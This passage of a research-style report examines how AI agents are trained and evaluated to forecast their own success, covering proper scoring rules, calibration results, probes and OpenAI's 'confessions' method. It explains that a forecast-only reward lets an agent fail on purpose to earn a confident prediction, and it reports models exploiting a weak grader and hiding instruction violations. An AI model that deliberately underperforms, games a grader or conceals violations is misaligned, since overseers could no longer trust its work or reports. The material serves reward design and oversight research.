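The cut-offs are good evidence that the models used their forecasts when deciding. But each model had to write its forecast and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have made the decision match the number it had just written. The reason for a high cut-off is also unclear. A model that declines a contract at 65% may give losses more weight than gains, or it may act as if 65% meant less than 50%. Asking for the decision in a separate conversation, and with much smaller stakes, would help distinguish these explanations.

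### A reward for accurate forecasts

Training can change the forecasts themselves. Developers can reward an agent with 1 minus the Brier score of its forecast, or 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because the Brier score is lowest on average for an honest forecast, this reward is highest when c equals the true probability of success, p:

Average reward = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

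With a 30% chance of success, an agent earns 0.79 on average by saying 30%, 0.63 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the true probability gives the highest expected score. Some rewards look reasonable but aren't proper. One example is 1 − |c − Y|, where c is the agent's stated probability of success and Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under this reward, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would average 0.58 by saying 30% and 0.70 by saying 0%, so it would learn to give extreme answers.

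The Brier reward has a loophole when the forecaster also does the task. An honest forecaster earns 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 when it has a 50% chance of success and 1 when it is certain to fail. An agent rewarded only for its forecasts could therefore fail on purpose and predict the failure. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* removes this incentive by also rewarding correct answers:

Reward = Y − (c − Y)²

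If an agent with a chance p of success forecasts honestly, the reward averages p − p(1 − p), or p². A better answer always raises this average, so the agent has a reason both to try and to forecast honestly.

This doesn't work with every proper rule. The logarithmic score adds ln c after a success and ln(1 − c) after a failure, so its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. An agent with a 50% chance of success that honestly predicts 50% would average 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. It would score higher by deliberately failing and predicting 0%, which earns zero.

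### Training on single answers

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, MIT researchers used the combined reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions. Each question required facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers often removed one or both paragraphs so that the model had to notice when it lacked information. They trained another copy only to answer correctly, then trained separate predictors on that copy's past results without changing the copy itself. One predictor was a second language model, and another was a probe, a simple formula applied to the copy's internal activity.

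The table compares the methods on a set of questions like those used in training and on six others. ECE is expected calibration error, and lower is better.

| Method | Familiar: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | New: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model as predictor | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
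| The same, with a probe as predictor | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The copy trained only to answer correctly has the scores we would expect if its confidence were 100% on every question. The combined reward improved calibration and discrimination, and lowered accuracy on familiar questions by less than one point.

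The forecasts still left a lot of uncertainty despite a low ECE of 0.03. Their Brier score on familiar questions was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for a forecaster who always said 62.1%. On new questions, the model ranked its answers as well as it did on familiar ones, but its calibration was much worse.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the analysis of its uncertainty that the model wrote before giving a number. When the researchers told the model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on familiar questions and from 0.21 to 0.26 on new ones. When they asked the copy trained only for correct answers to write an analysis, its ECE fell only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

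When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the combined reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate model trained as a predictor was better at discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

### Training on whole tasks

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast the outcome of whole attempts in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. In each of 120 rounds, the agent attempted four tasks six times each. With every action, it stated the chance that the attempt would succeed. Each forecast received a Brier reward based on how close it was to the attempt's outcome.

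The agent also earned a reward for succeeding, and a small one for writing its forecast in the right format. Hathidara tried four versions of the accuracy reward, each with a small bonus for spreading out the forecasts or keeping them away from 0% and 100%. All four reduced ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent still completed about 20% of its attempts. In a control version with no reward for accuracy, ECE was 0.43, so practice at giving forecasts doesn't explain the improvement.

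Much of the gain came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. Before training, its average forecast was 47.5%, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. That share is lower than 20% because failed attempts had more steps. After training, the average forecast was between 8% and 16%. The Brier scores fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054, which is about what an agent would score by always forecasting 5.7%.

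To test whether the agent had learned anything more, Hathidara controlled for task difficulty and step number, either of which can raise AUROC on its own. Ranking steps by their number alone gave an AUROC of 0.82, higher than the untrained agent's 0.74, but in the first three steps it was no better than chance. Within those steps, Hathidara compared tasks by their average forecasts, then compared attempts at the same task.

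| AUROC in the first three steps | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts together | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between tasks | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |

The agent seems to have got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. The overall gain was significant in all four versions, but the evidence for where it came from is weaker. The gain between tasks was significant in only one version, and the comparison between attempts used only the 15 to 20 tasks with both successes and failures, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

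The clearest change was in the first forecast. In one check, the untrained agent's first forecast was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks. After training, AUROC at the first step was between 0.64 and 0.70, although the agent hadn't yet seen the result of any action.

The training method may explain why the agent learned more about differences between tasks than between attempts at the same task. When all six attempts at a task fail, there is no success to compare them with, and the reward lowers every forecast for that task, including the first. Hathidara suggests that learning to tell attempts apart would need training that contrasts successes and failures at the same task.

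Hathidara also trained the agent on text-based games in TextWorld and reports that it got better at telling successful attempts from failed ones early on. But its AUROC over the first three steps rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, where guessing would score 0.5, and the control version scored 0.52. On the household tasks, a model with 14 billion parameters improved slightly overall, but the gain wasn't significant.

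These are small models that failed most of their tasks. An agent that usually succeeds would have to learn a different base rate of success, and may be better or worse at predicting its failures.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

The difference between tasks and attempts also matters for more capable coding agents. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two software issues ten times each. It fixed the first issue in nine attempts and the second in one. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first issue a 90% chance of success, and every attempt at the second a 10% chance, has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts. But its AUROC for either issue alone is 0.50, because it gives all ten attempts the same chance.

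With hundreds of tasks, nearly all the pairs of runs used to calculate an AUROC come from different tasks. In two of the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of pairs did. They tested predictors that read an agent's actions so far. In 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, the predictors' overall AUROC was about 0.66 to 0.67. For pairs of attempts at the same task, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth. In runs by three Llama models, this same-task AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after 20.

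Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then used the recorded runs to test how much such forecasts could help a developer on a fixed budget. Using the forecasts to choose which tasks to work on solved more tasks than using them to stop unpromising attempts. Stopping attempts early became worthwhile only when the AUROC between attempts reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. An agent trained to recognise hard tasks could therefore help an engineer decide whether to give it a repair, but would be much less useful for deciding whether to stop the repair halfway.

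### Correcting forecasts with past results

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and rescale its forecasts to fit its past results, for example with Platt scaling. This can greatly improve calibration on similar tasks, but it doesn't improve discrimination.

Rescaling can make forecasts less accurate when the tasks change. Suppose an agent forecasts 70% on hard repairs and completes 30% of them, so the developer subtracts 40 points from every forecast. The agent then moves to easy repairs, forecasts 80% and completes 90%. Subtracting 40 points turns a forecast that was 10 points too low into one that is 50 points too low. Since language models tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, this could well happen in practice.

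Much of the direct evidence comes from models that classify images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a correction fitted to clear satellite images on cloudy ones. It barely changed the expected calibration error, which was 0.400 before and 0.403 after. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that rescaling confidence helps when the images change slightly but can worsen calibration when they change severely.

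The table from *Beyond Binary Rewards* has the closest evidence for language models. On new questions, ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.24 for the second model trained as a predictor and from 0.10 to 0.38 for the probe. Both methods are more complicated than rescaling, but like rescaling, they relied on past results from one kind of question.

A correction can become inaccurate when the agent changes, even if the tasks stay the same. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) applied a predictor trained on some coding agents' runs to other agents, all working on the same 500 issues. The predictor's errors were usually similar for any two new agents, with median differences of 2 to 4 percentage points. But its confidence in success was about 14 points too high for GPT-5 mini, and its confidence in failure was about 11 points too high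 for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who switches to a new model should therefore check the correction against some of that model's results.

### Forecasts from internal activity

A model's internal activity may contain information that its stated forecast doesn't use. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's success before it writes anything, using its activations (the numbers it computes while reading the problem). For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor that used only the words in the problem.

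On problems from a school mathematics competition, the probes predicted the failures of another model, GPT-OSS-20B, better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did, so they were detecting more than which problems people find hard. They were also useful for choosing which of several models should answer a question. On one set of mathematics problems, choosing models this way matched the best model's accuracy at up to 70% lower cost.

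Predicting success was harder when the model reasoned for longer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so much of the information about success seems to have remained in a more complex form.

These results measure discrimination. A probe can also produce probabilities, but their calibration depends on the results used to train it, as the failure on new questions showed. The evidence for agents is less encouraging. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on two open models that had each attempted 500 software issues ten times. Early in a run, the probes were poor at predicting which attempts at the same issue would succeed.

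A simpler internal signal is the model's uncertainty about each next word. Hathidara found that in recorded household runs, this signal predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74. The untrained agent's stated forecasts reached 0.52, or 0.61 excluding steps where it gave no forecast. After training on recorded runs, the stated forecasts did slightly better than the internal signal, at 0.69 against 0.66. These figures pool all steps, so each score may partly reflect how long the attempt had lasted. Developers can use internal signals only with access to the model's internals, which most companies don't offer for their best models.

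### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a version of GPT-5 Thinking for honesty in a separate report, called a confession. After answering, the model is prompted to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. A second model grades the confession for honesty. This grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

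In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it hadn't followed the instruction.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. If it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

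OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader, and the model learned to exploit it. Its confessions still became more accurate, apparently because reporting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the separate reward for confessions. This suggests that training could reduce overclaiming.

It is less clear that confessions would improve forecasts. In a confession, the model states whether it followed an instruction but doesn't give a probability, so OpenAI's results don't measure calibration. They do show that the model can often tell its violations from its compliant answers, which is a form of discrimination. But most of the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake, so a confession is unlikely to reveal a faulty patch that the agent believes is correct.

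Developers could still separate the rewards, as with confessions, by applying the Brier reward only to an agent's forecast and rewarding the work only for its quality. The agent then wouldn't gain by failing predictably. Unlike the reward for confessions, the Brier reward would require knowing whether the work succeeded.
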